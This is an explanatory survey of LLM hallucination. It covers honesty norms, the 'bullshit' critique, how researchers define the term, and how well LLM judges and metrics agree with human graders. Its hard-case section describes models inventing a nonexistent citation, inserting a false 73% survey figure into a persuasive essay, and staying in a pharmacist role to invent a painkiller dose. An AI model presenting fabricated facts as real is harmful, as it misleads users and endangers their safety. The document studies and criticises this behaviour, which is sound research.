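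The exemption covers persuasive essays as well as the pretence Searle describes. A persuasive essay is not fiction, because its writer wants readers to believe it, but when Claude writes one for a user, both know that Claude is not speaking for itself. The exemption does not cover deception, which Askell and Carlsmith describe as trying to create false beliefs that people have not agreed to and would not agree to if they understood what was happening.

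Honesty alone does not prevent hallucination, because a speaker can sincerely believe and repeat a false date. Askell and Carlsmith partly address this by asking Claude to be calibrated, meaning that it should not convey more confidence than it has. They also acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match their document.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the company's equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. It is organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". An invented lighthouse keeper in a story the user asked for does not breach that standard. The request fits more naturally under another of the values,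 faithfulness to human intent.

OpenAI and Anthropic reach similar results by different means. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz listed "Do not lie" as a user-level rule in an earlier version of the spec. He finds the new version similar in substance, and notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that users can still explicitly override user-level principles. Under such a scheme, a user who wants to be lied to overrides a rule, whereas Anthropic's scheme needs no override because a performative assertion never breaks a rule. The difference matters most when a user drifts into a story without announcing it, though OpenAI's new guidance on using context to work out what people intend should narrow the difference.

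### Indifference to truth

Searle's account assumes that a speaker who isn't pretending is trying to say something true. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, deny that this describes a chatbot. Their 2024 article "ChatGPT is bullshit" takes its central term from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He argued that bullshitters do not care whether what they say is true, unlike liars, who care what the truth is because they want to hide it.

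Hicks and colleagues argue that a language model produces likely sequences of words by the same process whether they are true or false. They object to "hallucination" because it suggests that the model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, and they think "confabulation" misleads in a similar way. They call the output at least "soft bullshit", text produced without concern for its truth. "Hard bullshit" also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. ChatGPT's makers designed it to sound as if it cared about truth, and Hicks and colleagues suggest more tentatively that it produces hard bullshit too, if that design gives it something like intentions.

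Chen and Wang scored Qwen2.5's answers for hallucination and for expressed confidence, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The correlation between the two scores was 0.009, so the model's confidence gave almost no indication of whether an answer was sound. However, this result comes from one model, and many of the questions were designed to mislead.

True and false outputs may be distinguishable even though they have the same origin. A thermometer has no concern for truth and produces right and wrong readings by the same physical process, but its readings still depend on the temperature. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, disagreement between a model's two answers carried some information about error. Sui and colleagues mention research that compares a model's answers with signs of truthfulness in its internal workings. Hicks and colleagues could reply that tracking the truth is not the same as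 caring about it. That is a fair point about the model's character, but a user deciding whether to believe an answer only needs the model to track the truth.

The argument from indifference also has trouble with fiction. Murdoch did not care whether her second lieutenant existed, but her novel is not bullshit, because she did not present him as real. To distinguish a requested story from a fabricated biography, Hicks and colleagues would need to consider whether each text is presented as true, as Searle does. Their argument works better as a warning that a fluent, true answer is no evidence of concern for truth than as a way to separate acceptable inventions from errors.

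### Four hard cases

Suppose a model writes a chapter of a historical novel in which the Battle of Waterloo takes place in June 1816, a year late. The date may be what the novelist wanted if she asked for an alternative history, but in a realistic novel it is a mistake of the same kind as the impossible route to Paddington. Anthropic's rule would not make it dishonest, since both sides know that the chapter is fiction, so a text can be honest and still contain a factual mistake. Under Chen and Wang's definition, the date in the alternative history oddly counts as worthless even if the plot depends on it, because nobody can now move the battle to 1816 and the date is therefore not realisable.

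A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's blog used the example of historical fiction to object to a proposed default that models should not say untrue things. The reader thought that even with an exception for requested stories, the default would make models less creative and less willing to speculate. A novelist may need an accurate account of how a musket is loaded but be free to change where Wellington was on the battlefield. She must either tell the model which facts are fixed or rely on it to infer them from the genre.

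**An invented citation for a new drug target.** A researcher asks a model for ideas, and it proposes a protein that nobody has linked to the disease, citing an article that does not exist. She wanted untested claims like the proposal, but the citation is a false claim about the published record. Askell and Carlsmith's exemption for brainstorming applies only if both sides know that the content is not a sincere assertion. The researcher knows that the protein is speculative, but she has no reason to think that the article is invented.

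The citation also undermines the brainstorming. Researchers use earlier findings to decide which ideas deserve an expensive experiment, so a false finding distorts the convergent phase that Jiang and colleagues rely on. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule that one falsehood spoils a response, the whole reply would count as an error, while a rater following Chen and Wang might call it all valuable because of the protein. Raters can avoid both judgments by assessing the two claims separately.

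A user asks for an essay in favour of banning cars from a city centre. The model writes that 73% of local shopkeepers support the ban, but the only survey found 31%. The user agreed to a one-sided essay, but not to a false figure. A note that the essay omits opposing arguments would not alert her that the figure is false. Searle's view that fiction writers only pretend to assert what they write does not excuse the figure either, because the user will assert it herself when she publishes the essay.

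If a user asks a model to make up a figure for her essay, the model isn't deceiving her, but it is helping her deceive her readers. Askell and Carlsmith treat that as a question of harm, separate from the honesty of Claude's own assertions. A grader who checks only whether the figure is true would give this essay the same score as one in which the model invented the figure without telling her, although the model misled her only in the second case.

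A user may not notice that a conversation has left fiction. For example, a user spends an hour on a detective story in which the model plays a pharmacist. She then asks the pharmacist how many painkillers a person can safely take in a day, because she has a headache and has half forgotten that she is talking to a character. The model stays in the role and invents a number. Searle holds that the author's intention decides what is fiction, so if the model is the author, the number is still part of the story. Under Anthropic's rule, the number is not a performative assertion, because the user no longer takes it as one.

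Anthropic's rule protects her better, but the model has to detect that she has moved from fiction to a sincere question, even when the question would also suit the plot. In the tarot case, the user can step outside the framework and ask directly, but that does not help someone who has not noticed that she is still inside one. Pilcher and Tütüncü's switch has the same weakness, since she may have chosen the imaginative mode an hour earlier. She may also mistake a real warning for dialogue when the model drops the role to give it.

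When a story has a pharmacist state a dose, it is often safest for the model to give a correct one, which serves the user and rarely harms the story. If the plot needs a wrong dose, the model can say plainly outside the story that it is wrong. A grader who sees only the pharmacist's line can check the dose, but needs the earlier conversation to judge whether the user was likely to rely on it.

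## Surveys of how researchers use the word

The disputes over fiction and indifference to truth are about what "hallucination" ought to cover. Several teams have read through the literature or questioned its authors to find out what researchers actually mean by the word. Another team asked ordinary users how reliable they found chatbots.

### Definitions in 333 records

Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched 14 databases in medicine, computing and general science for work published between January 2013 and October 2023. They got 3,753 hits and kept the 333 that defined hallucination in language models, whether the definition was original or borrowed. A search for "hallucination" in a medical database also finds work on patients who hear voices, so these figures don't show that nine in ten researchers leave the word undefined.

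More than half of the 333 records are about academic work (88) or health (82). Nineteen are about summarisation and only four are about translation, where the current use of the word mostly began. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions outside computer science before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their list is in date order, and the first entry from 2023 is the 52nd.

The definitions disagree even within one field. In translation, one entry defines hallucination as output that is fluent but unrelated to the input, and another as output that contains more information than the reference text, which would include a correct extra detail. A 2023 entry on investment portfolios defines it as text the model generates "without a solid conceptual framework behind it", which could apply to every sentence a model writes, true or false. An entry from health research requires the model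 to believe, falsely, that its statement is correct, so it would apply to nothing if models have no beliefs.

Maleki and colleagues also summarised the definitions field by field, but they used ChatGPT 3.5 to extract the key points, and most of the summaries are some version of "deviates from factual accuracy". The definitions, which they collected by hand, are better evidence. They left out image research, where the word had a positive sense, because they were studying language models. This omission matters for creative uses, because their 333 records can't show how often researchers use the word for something they want.

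In a second study from 2024, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited 103 papers on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), the study found the same lack of agreement, and a gap between how researchers define hallucination and how the people affected by it experience it.

### Confident errors and admitted doubt

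Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, cite a steady fall since 2021 in the share of papers that define "hallucination". They also did their own audit of all 91 text-based papers with the word in their titles from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. They sorted each paper by its definition and recorded whether it distinguished hallucination from uncertainty, used signs of uncertainty as a stand-in for hallucination, or treated all wrong outputs alike. They published the classification of every paper, so readers can compare each paper's definition with its treatment of uncertainty.

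| Definition of hallucination | Papers | Distinguishes it from uncertainty, at least partly | Uses uncertainty as a stand-in | Treats all wrong outputs alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident or plausible error | 32 (35%) | 15 | 7 | 10 |
| Any factual error | 36 (40%) | 6 | 3 | 27 |
| Output unfaithful to a given text | 19 (21%) | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4 (4%) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
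| **All papers** | **91** | **25** | **11** | **55** |

Fewer than half of the papers that define hallucination as a *confident* error (first row) distinguish it from doubt, even partly. Kim and colleagues report that 23% of all papers do so, although 25 papers would be 27%, because they stopped following any paper that used one of the last two definitions.

Sorting papers into four categories loses some detail. *HalluLens* is counted under "any factual error", although its standard of consistency with the input and training data fits none of the four.

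Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers, and collected their answers before telling them the hypotheses. Twenty-three agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said their own work had done so. Respondents could also pick the features they thought most important for classifying hallucinations. Nineteen chose whether the model lacks a piece of knowledge or misapplies knowledge it has, and 18 chose the cause of the error. Very few chose the type of task.

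The sample is small. Even if the 24 respondents were a random draw from the field, four out of 24 would be compatible with a true share between about 7% and 36%, and 23 out of 24 with one between about 80% and 99%. They were also volunteers, and authors who care about definitions may have been more willing to reply. The gap between principle and practice is too wide for these limitations to explain, and the audit also supports it. It is less clear what the 23 agreed to, because "uncertainty" in the question covered both doubt that a model states ("I'm not sure, but maybe 1797") and doubt that researchers estimate from its probabilities. An author could reasonably consider estimated doubt distinct from hallucination and still want to count a hedged falsehood as a hallucination.

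### What a count of definitions can settle

These differences change the hallucination rates that researchers report. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) offers a definition that doesn't fit any one of the four in the audit. It defines a hallucination as a statement "presented without qualifying language" that a human expert judges to be incoherent, incorrect or unverified. Suppose an expert reads 100 answers from one model and finds 60 correct, 15 wrong and unhedged, 10 wrong but hedged, and 15 unhedged but impossible for her to verify. The same 100 answers give a hallucination rate of 15% if only confident errors count, 25% if every factual error counts, and 30% under the paper's definition.

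An audit can therefore show that two published rates aren't comparable, which is useful to know before choosing between two products or methods, but it can't show which rate is right. If every paper adopted the confident-error definition, rates would be easier to compare, but that wouldn't make the definition any more correct.

Kim and colleagues also give a reason to count only confident errors as hallucinations that doesn't depend on how many researchers use the word this way. They argue that confident errors are more dangerous because they lack the hedging that would prompt a reader to check. Under this definition, a developer could bring the hallucination rate to zero by training a model to hedge everything. Kim and colleagues partly address this by asking researchers to report expressed uncertainty as a separate category, which would reveal constant hedging. They also report that, in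 tests of 14 existing detection methods, many flagged expressed doubt more readily than confident error. A harder problem for their argument is that people also act on hedged statements. For example, a patient who reads that a drug combination is "probably safe" may take it.

Counts of definitions also don't show how many researchers find hallucination useful. All four categories in the audit describe a fault, yet at least three of the 91 papers find a use for it. Sui and colleagues defend confabulation. *CRUSH4SQL* has a model invent a plausible database layout, which is then used to search the real one. *Null-Shot Prompting* describes telling a model to consult a section of examples that doesn't exist, which can improve its performance on some tasks. Kim and colleagues filed all three under "any factual error". This is reasonable, since someone can define hallucination as error and still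 find it useful, but it means that an audit of definitions will miss this opinion. Measuring how common it is would require asking researchers directly.

### The dispute over replacement words

Some researchers want to drop "hallucination" altogether. Maleki and colleagues cite two objections that Østergaard and a co-author raised in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. The first is that AI systems have no senses, so they can't perceive things that aren't there. The second is that the metaphor links a fault in machines to mental illness, schizophrenia in particular, and may add to the stigma.

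The second complaint applies equally to "delusion" and "confabulation", so Maleki and colleagues are wary of both. They favour "fabrication", "stochastic parroting" and "hasty generalization". But these terms don't cover the same outputs, so changing the word would also change which outputs researchers count. One of their sources defines fact fabrication as inventing inaccurate information that is not in the training data, while another defines stochastic parroting as repeating the training data or its patterns. By these definitions, a model that repeats a popular misconception from its training data is parroting but not fabricating. Maleki and colleagues see parroting as the reason for fabrication, which may be true of some errors but can't be true of this one.

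The figure usually quoted for researchers' preferred term comes from the survey by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues. Kim and colleagues report that 40.46% preferred "fabrication", but they don't say of whom. It can't be all 171 practitioners, since 69 of them would be 40.35% and 70 would be 40.94%.

Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, think "confabulation" is a better general term than "hallucination" because of its medical sense. They would also divide the errors among six terms from psychology. One is *source amnesia*, remembering a fact but not where it came from. Their example is a small Llama model that described detritivores (animals that feed on dead matter) and, when asked for a citation, gave a paper that doesn't exist. A person with source amnesia might say they had forgotten the source, so the term fits a missing source better than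 an invented one.

Berberette and colleagues object to "hallucination" partly because models have no experiences, and they deny elsewhere in the paper that the word implies any intention. But they attribute an intention to the model when they describe their substitute, "confabulation", as misleading output generated "with the intention of accurately fulfilling the user's prompt".

The larger difficulty with "confabulation" is that researchers already use it in several senses. Sui and colleagues use it for a tendency to turn information into a story. *ReFACT* (2025) attributes a different sense to them: fluent, plausible text with subtle factual errors, such as the claim that mitochondria produce glucose. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) applies the word to people, using a method called *provoked confabulation* in which someone answers a question without knowing the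 answer. One person, asked about a type of American retirement account, made up a flat 15% tax on withdrawals.

Two further senses conflict. In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues used *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely a model's repeated answers vary in meaning, to detect confabulations, which they defined as arbitrary wrong answers that may well change the next time the model is asked. Kim and colleagues use the word for an error that persists. The model must be wrong, and express no doubt, under every rewording and setting that the researchers try. If any of these produces the correct answer, they call the error a *semantic illusion*, after the mistake people make when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Yarin Gal of Oxford is an author of both papers.

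A question about a birthday shows where the two senses differ. *Why language models hallucinate* describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

| The model's answers, all without any expressed doubt | Confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues? | Confabulation for Kim and colleagues? |
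|---|---|---|
| A different wrong date each time, never the right one | Yes | Yes |
| The same wrong date each time | No | Yes |
| Usually a different wrong date, occasionally the right one | Yes | No, a semantic illusion |

A method that catches nearly all confabulations in the first sense could therefore miss many in the second, and a reader who knew only the word would not realize this. *Why language models hallucinate* keeps the term "hallucination", though it acknowledges that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". Kim and colleagues also keep it, for both of their types. Because "confabulation" is used in different senses, keeping "hallucination" seems less confusing, as long as each paper states what it is counting.

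### How reliable users think the output is

Müller and colleagues study readers' judgments. Their System Hallucination Scale is a questionnaire that a user fills in after talking to a chatbot. It has ten statements, two for each of five topics: factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation, and response to correction. One statement in each pair is favourable ("The response was factually reliable") and the other unfavourable. The user rates both from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). If p is the rating of the favourable statement and n that of the unfavourable one, the score for the topic is

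s = (p − n) / 4

A user who agrees with the first (+1) and disagrees with the second (−1) gives a score of 0.5. The overall score is the average over the five topics and runs from −1 to +1.

In October and November 2025, 193 adults with no professional background in AI each tried two of five popular chatbots, completing 386 questionnaires in total. Participants wrote their own questions, including at least three on matters they knew or could easily check and at least three designed to trap the model. The average score was 0.24. Factual accuracy scored highest, at 0.34, and deceptive presentation lowest, at 0.09. Participants agreed in 23% of the questionnaires that the chatbot had often produced false information, but in 44% that it had presented false information confidently and misleadingly.

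Müller and colleagues conclude that users were bothered less by the errors than by being unable to spot them. They may be right, but the survey's wording could explain part of the low score. One of the two statements on deceptive presentation reads "False or fabricated information was easy to recognize", and a user who noticed no false information has no good way to rate it. Neutral ratings on both statements give a score of zero. Users' paired answers were also least consistent on this topic.

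In one trap, a participant asked for the career of "the famous fictional chemist Dr. Alistair Finch", from a named novel, and for three quotations from peer-reviewed articles criticising his work. Müller and colleagues want the model to point out the false premise, and treat an invented answer as a fault. But the participant called Finch fictional, so a model that makes up a career for him might have interpreted the prompt as a request for fiction. Invented quotations are harder to excuse, since the participant asked for them as if they were real.

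The scale needs no reference answer, so researchers could use it for open-ended advice or disputed questions. But users can't report errors they don't notice, so a convincingly wrong chatbot will score well. Answers to the ten statements are closely correlated (Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, was 0.87), though Müller and colleagues point out that the trap questions probably raised that figure. They have not yet compared the scores with any objective measure of error, but they propose to do so on at least 200 recorded conversations, with experts checking each claim. They say the scale should be renamed or rebuilt if the correlation is below 0.20.

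## Tests of automatic graders against human judgement

Few researchers can pay people to grade thousands of answers, so a program usually compares each answer with the reference answer and labels it correct or hallucinated. Researchers use these labels to rank models, and the labels also determine which hallucination detectors appear to work. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six sets of automatic measures on output from 37 language models and found that the measures often disagreed with people, though grading by GPT-4 did best overall.

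*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this disagreement to different standards. People judged whether an answer was true, while many graders judged whether the reference answer supported it.

### Two criteria behind one label

Let R be the set of reference answers to a question, and c a claim in the model's answer. R ⊨ c means that R gives enough evidence for c, R ⊭ c means that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer is a hallucination if, for at least one of its claims,

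R ⊭ c

Under the factuality criterion, it is a hallucination if, for at least one of its claims,

R ⊨ ¬c, or c is a specific factual claim and is not true

The two criteria often agree. If the reference answer is "Paris", both accept "Paris" and reject "Lyon". They also reject "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is both unsupported and false.

The faithfulness and factuality criteria give different results when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference answer doesn't mention. One question in the study asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model replied that the river flows through Melbourne, "which is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria". The added detail is true, but the reference answer neither supports nor contradicts it. The reply is therefore a hallucination under the faithfulness criterion but not under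 the factuality criterion.

The factuality criterion is less clear about specific claims that nobody can confirm or refute. Read literally, the formula counts a specific claim as an error unless annotators have judged it true. The written instructions to annotators count only claims they judge false, so an unverifiable detail would pass. This difference matters little for trivia, but it would matter a great deal for a biography of an obscure person.

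### How the graders compared with people

Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from the public tests TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered each question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers by the factuality criterion, consulting Wikipedia or a web search where the reference answer was not enough, and found 401 hallucinations. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed on 271, with a kappa of 0.808.

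Seven LLM judges then graded the same 900 answers. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim the reference answer did not support, and prohibited the use of outside knowledge. Another specified that "absent from reference" does not mean contradicted, and that correct extra details are not hallucinations. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B's answers, of which the first annotator had accepted 147 and rejected 153.

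| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, factuality prompt | Correct answers flagged | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 | 0.619 | 144 → 40 | 0 → 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 | 0.626 | 117 → 32 | 2 → 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.389 | 0.601 | 72 → 23 | 19 → 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 | 0.706 | 28 → 24 | 18 → 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.378 | 0.496 | 60 → 15 | 33 → 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213 | 0.428 | 89 → 34 | 28 → 52 |
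| Llama-3-8B | 0.278 | 0.218 | 65 → 2 | 43 → 117 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers, so its labels gave almost no information about which ones were false. This doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is a poor judge, because the prompt asked for support from a short reference answer and most of Mistral's replies went beyond what the reference contained. Claude Opus 4.7's labels hardly changed between prompts, perhaps because it was already overlooking true additions that the faithfulness prompt told it to count. Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why the two judges differed. A test designer using the faithfulness prompt would have reported a hallucination rate of 99% with GPT-5.4 and 54% with Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 51% according to human judges.

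The two prompts also differed in layout, since the factuality prompt included a decision tree. To separate the effects of criterion and layout, Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade all 900 answers with four prompts, pairing each criterion with a short and a structured layout. Kappa was higher for factuality (0.714 short, 0.739 structured) than for faithfulness (0.409 short, 0.305 structured) in both layouts, so the gain came from the criterion.

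Llama-3-8B is the exception, because it accepted nearly everything when instructed that absence from the reference was not an error, and missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations. It had passed a check with six simple cases but did not apply the rule reliably to real answers.

Graders that don't use an LLM judge did worse than the best judges. ROUGE-L scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with the reference answer. By the usual formula, the correct reply about the Yarra scores 0.10 against "Melbourne", because 18 of its 19 words are not in the reference. The wrong answer "No, you cannot teach an old dog new tricks" would score 0.78 against one of TruthfulQA's reference answers, "Yes, you can teach an old dog new tricks". Valjakka and colleagues list several published evaluations of hallucination detectors that accept an answer only if its ROUGE-L score reaches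 about 0.3 or 0.5. Either cut-off would reject the Yarra reply. The best cut-offs on their own data were between 0.03 and 0.07, and even those gave kappas below 0.5.

An entailment model that took the reference answer as its premise made the opposite error. At the standard cut-off, it missed only 6 of the 401 hallucinations but wrongly flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers as hallucinations. A premise as short as "Melbourne" entails very little, so almost any full-sentence answer will fail the test.

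### Added detail and answer length

To test whether true additions cause these false alarms, Valjakka and colleagues took 140 answers that both annotators had accepted and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the core answer, without adding or rewording anything. People checked the results and discarded two. The average length of the other 138 fell from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, wrongly flagged 52.9% of the originals but only 23.2% of the shortened versions. Forty-five answers went from flagged to accepted, and four went the other way. Added detail was not the only cause, since GPT-5-mini flagged 32 of the shortened answers.

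Even with the right criterion, judges agree less with human annotators on longer answers. The three best judges, using the factuality prompt, disagreed with the first annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 *tokens* (words or word fragments) and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. More than a quarter of the 900 answers had hit a length limit and broken off mid-text. On these, Claude Opus 4.7's kappa was 0.58, compared with 0.75 for the second annotator. On complete answers, which were mostly shorter, the kappas were 0.81 and 0.83.

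The best judges therefore came close to human agreement on short, complete answers, where a reference answer is most likely to cover everything the model wrote. Agreement fell as answers got longer, even though the longest in the study were only about a paragraph. This is a reason to be cautious about using the same judges on essays or full biographies, though it doesn't show how much further agreement would fall.

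### Answers with planted errors

Human labels are expensive and sometimes wrong, as the two annotators' 29 disagreements show. An alternative is to add known, increasing amounts of error to correct answers and see whether a grader's scores fall. *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?", Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. A language model paraphrased each answer, then wrote four more versions, each with more of the facts changed. Gatti Pinheiro writes in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, a blog post on the same project, that 80% of the facts were different in the last version.

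One question is which country the United States won its independence from. The first damaged version of the answer moves the adoption of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776. The second also changes the year to 1781, the third calls the federal holiday "an unofficial event", and the fourth replaces British rule with Spanish rule.

Gharsallah and colleagues measured each grader with Kendall's tau, which is −1 if the scores always fall as the damage increases and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Six LLM judges had values between −0.70 and −0.86. RAGAS, a tool that splits answers into claims and compares them with the reference answer, reached −0.95. A cheaper version that used an entailment model for the comparison reached −0.94 or −0.96, depending on which language model split the answers.

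An entailment model did very well here but very badly in Valjakka and colleagues' study. Splitting the answer into claims probably helped, as did the longer reference answers (250 to 700 characters). But the test also never adds true details, only errors, so a grader that measures faithfulness and one that measures factuality should both score well. A planted-error test like this can show that a grader detects changes, but not whether it would accept a correct answer that contains more than the reference.

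The design also puts LLM judges at a disadvantage. The first three damaged versions of the independence answer still say that the colonies left British rule, which is what the question asked. A judge that gave all three high marks might have been grading how well each one answered the question, whereas the test rewards counting altered facts.

The steps are also unequal in size. One change in the example replaces "two days earlier" with "several days earlier", which is far less serious than a change of colonial power. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that the damage varies. They had two evaluators compare the program's versions with a human expert's for 20 questions, without knowing which was which. Most comparisons ended in a tie, but the evaluators agreed little with each other (kappa 0.113), so their choices are weak evidence that the levels are right.

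Planted errors may not resemble the ones models make unprompted. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* notes that most hallucination benchmarks use errors that a language model was asked to write, including 35,000 by ChatGPT in the HaluEval test. A grader may have learned to recognise that style of error. If so, its score on these benchmarks would overstate how well it does on ordinary output.

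### When the reference answer is wrong

Both kinds of test assume that the reference answer contains no errors. This is a safe assumption for a question about the capital of France but less safe for difficult research questions. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics from specialists, each with a solution that a program could check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several of them. When the specialists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and each corrected solution matched the model's answer. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

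A grader that agreed perfectly with the original solutions would have marked those correct answers wrong. Chandra and colleagues also found two problems that did not specify which of several conventions to use, so more than one answer was defensible. They changed the grading key to accept the conventions the models had chosen.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same faults on a larger scale. Physicists examined 308 apparent model errors from six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to graders that rejected a correct answer, and only 19 to the model. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although this equals the reference answer, √6P/18. A question about the energy of a magnetic model did not specify which of two standard operators to use, and the choice changes the energy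 by a factor of four.

For four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. This can reveal correct answers that the grader rejected, but not wrong answers that it accepted because they matched a wrong reference. Such matches could become more common, since some of the specialists who wrote problems for *TheoPhysEval* had used AI tools to solve them. For CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems on the physics of materials, Ansari and colleagues reviewed every question, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, so the increase did not come from reviewing the model's failures alone. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the repairs involved judgement.

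A wrong reference answer about a disputed historical cause would be much harder to detect than one in physics, where specialists can rework the problem. If a model disagreed with the reference about the historical cause, its answer would look like one more opinion.

### The validation gap

Reference-free methods avoid these problems in use, but researchers still face them when testing the methods. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. Its detector learns from answers to quiz questions, labelled by comparison with reference answers, and afterwards receives only a question and an answer. Müller and colleagues point out that reference-based checking excludes most open-ended advice, reasoning and forecasting, so these are the tasks where a reference-free method would be most useful and its accuracy is least certain.

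Faulty labels widen the gap. If the labels count true additions as hallucinations, as the faithfulness criterion does, a detector that gave longer answers higher scores would have a good AUROC even if it could not tell true statements from false ones.

Some researchers test part of the extrapolation. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a public competition, tests detectors on new questions in one task and on new questions answered by new models in another. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) trains a detector on news questions from 2024 and 2025 and tests it on 365 questions about events from January to June 2026. These are useful checks that a detector has not merely memorised its training questions. But the new questions also have known answers, which the researchers needed to score the results.

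Extrapolating from the tests is most reasonable when an answer exists but nobody has stored it. For example, a user might ask what year a small-town library opened. Like the test questions, this question has one short correct answer, and the model is likely to fail in the same way, by guessing when it does not know. If the model's guesses varied between attempts on the test questions, they will probably vary here too.

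The share of false answers among those a detector passes may change with the questions, even if the detector performs just as well. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. If 20% of a model's answers are false, about 5% of those the detector passes will be false (0.04 out of 0.76). If the questions are more obscure and 70% of the answers are false, the figure rises to 34% (0.14 out of 0.41). The detector's AUROC may not have changed, but a user has much less reason to trust an answer it passes.

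The extrapolation fails when the signal changes meaning. Varied answers to a trivia question suggest guessing, but varied answers about the fall of the western Roman Empire may reflect real disagreement among scholars. A consistent answer to an open research question may reflect a shared, untested assumption. An LLM judge may also know less than the model it is grading. In *TheoPhysEval*, even the specialists who set the problems had to recheck their own work before they could see that the model was right.

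Forecasts are the one case in which researchers can get a reference answer by waiting. They can record a detector's scores before an event and, once the outcome is known, calculate the AUROC as they would for trivia. The result would apply to forecasts of a similar kind and difficulty.

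## Checking each claim against evidence found later

A grader without a reference answer can look for evidence after the model replies. Most systems that check long texts this way follow the same steps, which the GPT-3 reply about Kyunghyun Cho can illustrate.

A language model first splits the reply into claims and rewrites each one to make sense on its own. For example, it replaces "he" with Cho's name, because a search for "he co-chaired ICML 2015" would not identify anyone. It then selects the claims that can be checked, which should exclude the opinion that Cho is the most intelligent person on Earth. For each remaining claim, a program retrieves passages from Wikipedia or the web, and a language model reads them and gives a verdict. Finally, the program combines the verdicts into a score for the whole reply.

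### Wikipedia and web search as evidence

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) scored a model by the share of its claims that a chosen source supports, excluding replies in which the model declined to answer. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split the biographies into claims, people corrected the splits, and other people checked each claim against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which combines a language model with a search engine, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the most obscure.

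Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic checkers. The best one for each system came within 1.4 percentage points of the human score. That accuracy applies to averages, where opposite mistakes cancel out. ChatGPT judged single claims better than a checker that combined a small Llama model with a statistical test, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims. It therefore scored ChatGPT's own biographies too high, at 65.1%, while the Llama checker's mistakes nearly balanced and gave 58.7%.

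Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. SAFE agreed with the human labels from *FActScore* on 72% of about 16,000 claims. Wei and colleagues re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. However, the human annotators had used only Wikipedia, so in some of those 76 cases they may have correctly reported that Wikipedia lacked the information.

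### Precision, recall and F1@K

FActScore measures *precision*, the share of a reply's claims that have support. A model can raise its precision by writing only one safe sentence, so Wei and colleagues added *recall*, which measures progress towards a target number of supported facts, K. If S is the number of supported claims and T the number of claims scored, then

precision = S / T

recall = min(S / K, 1)

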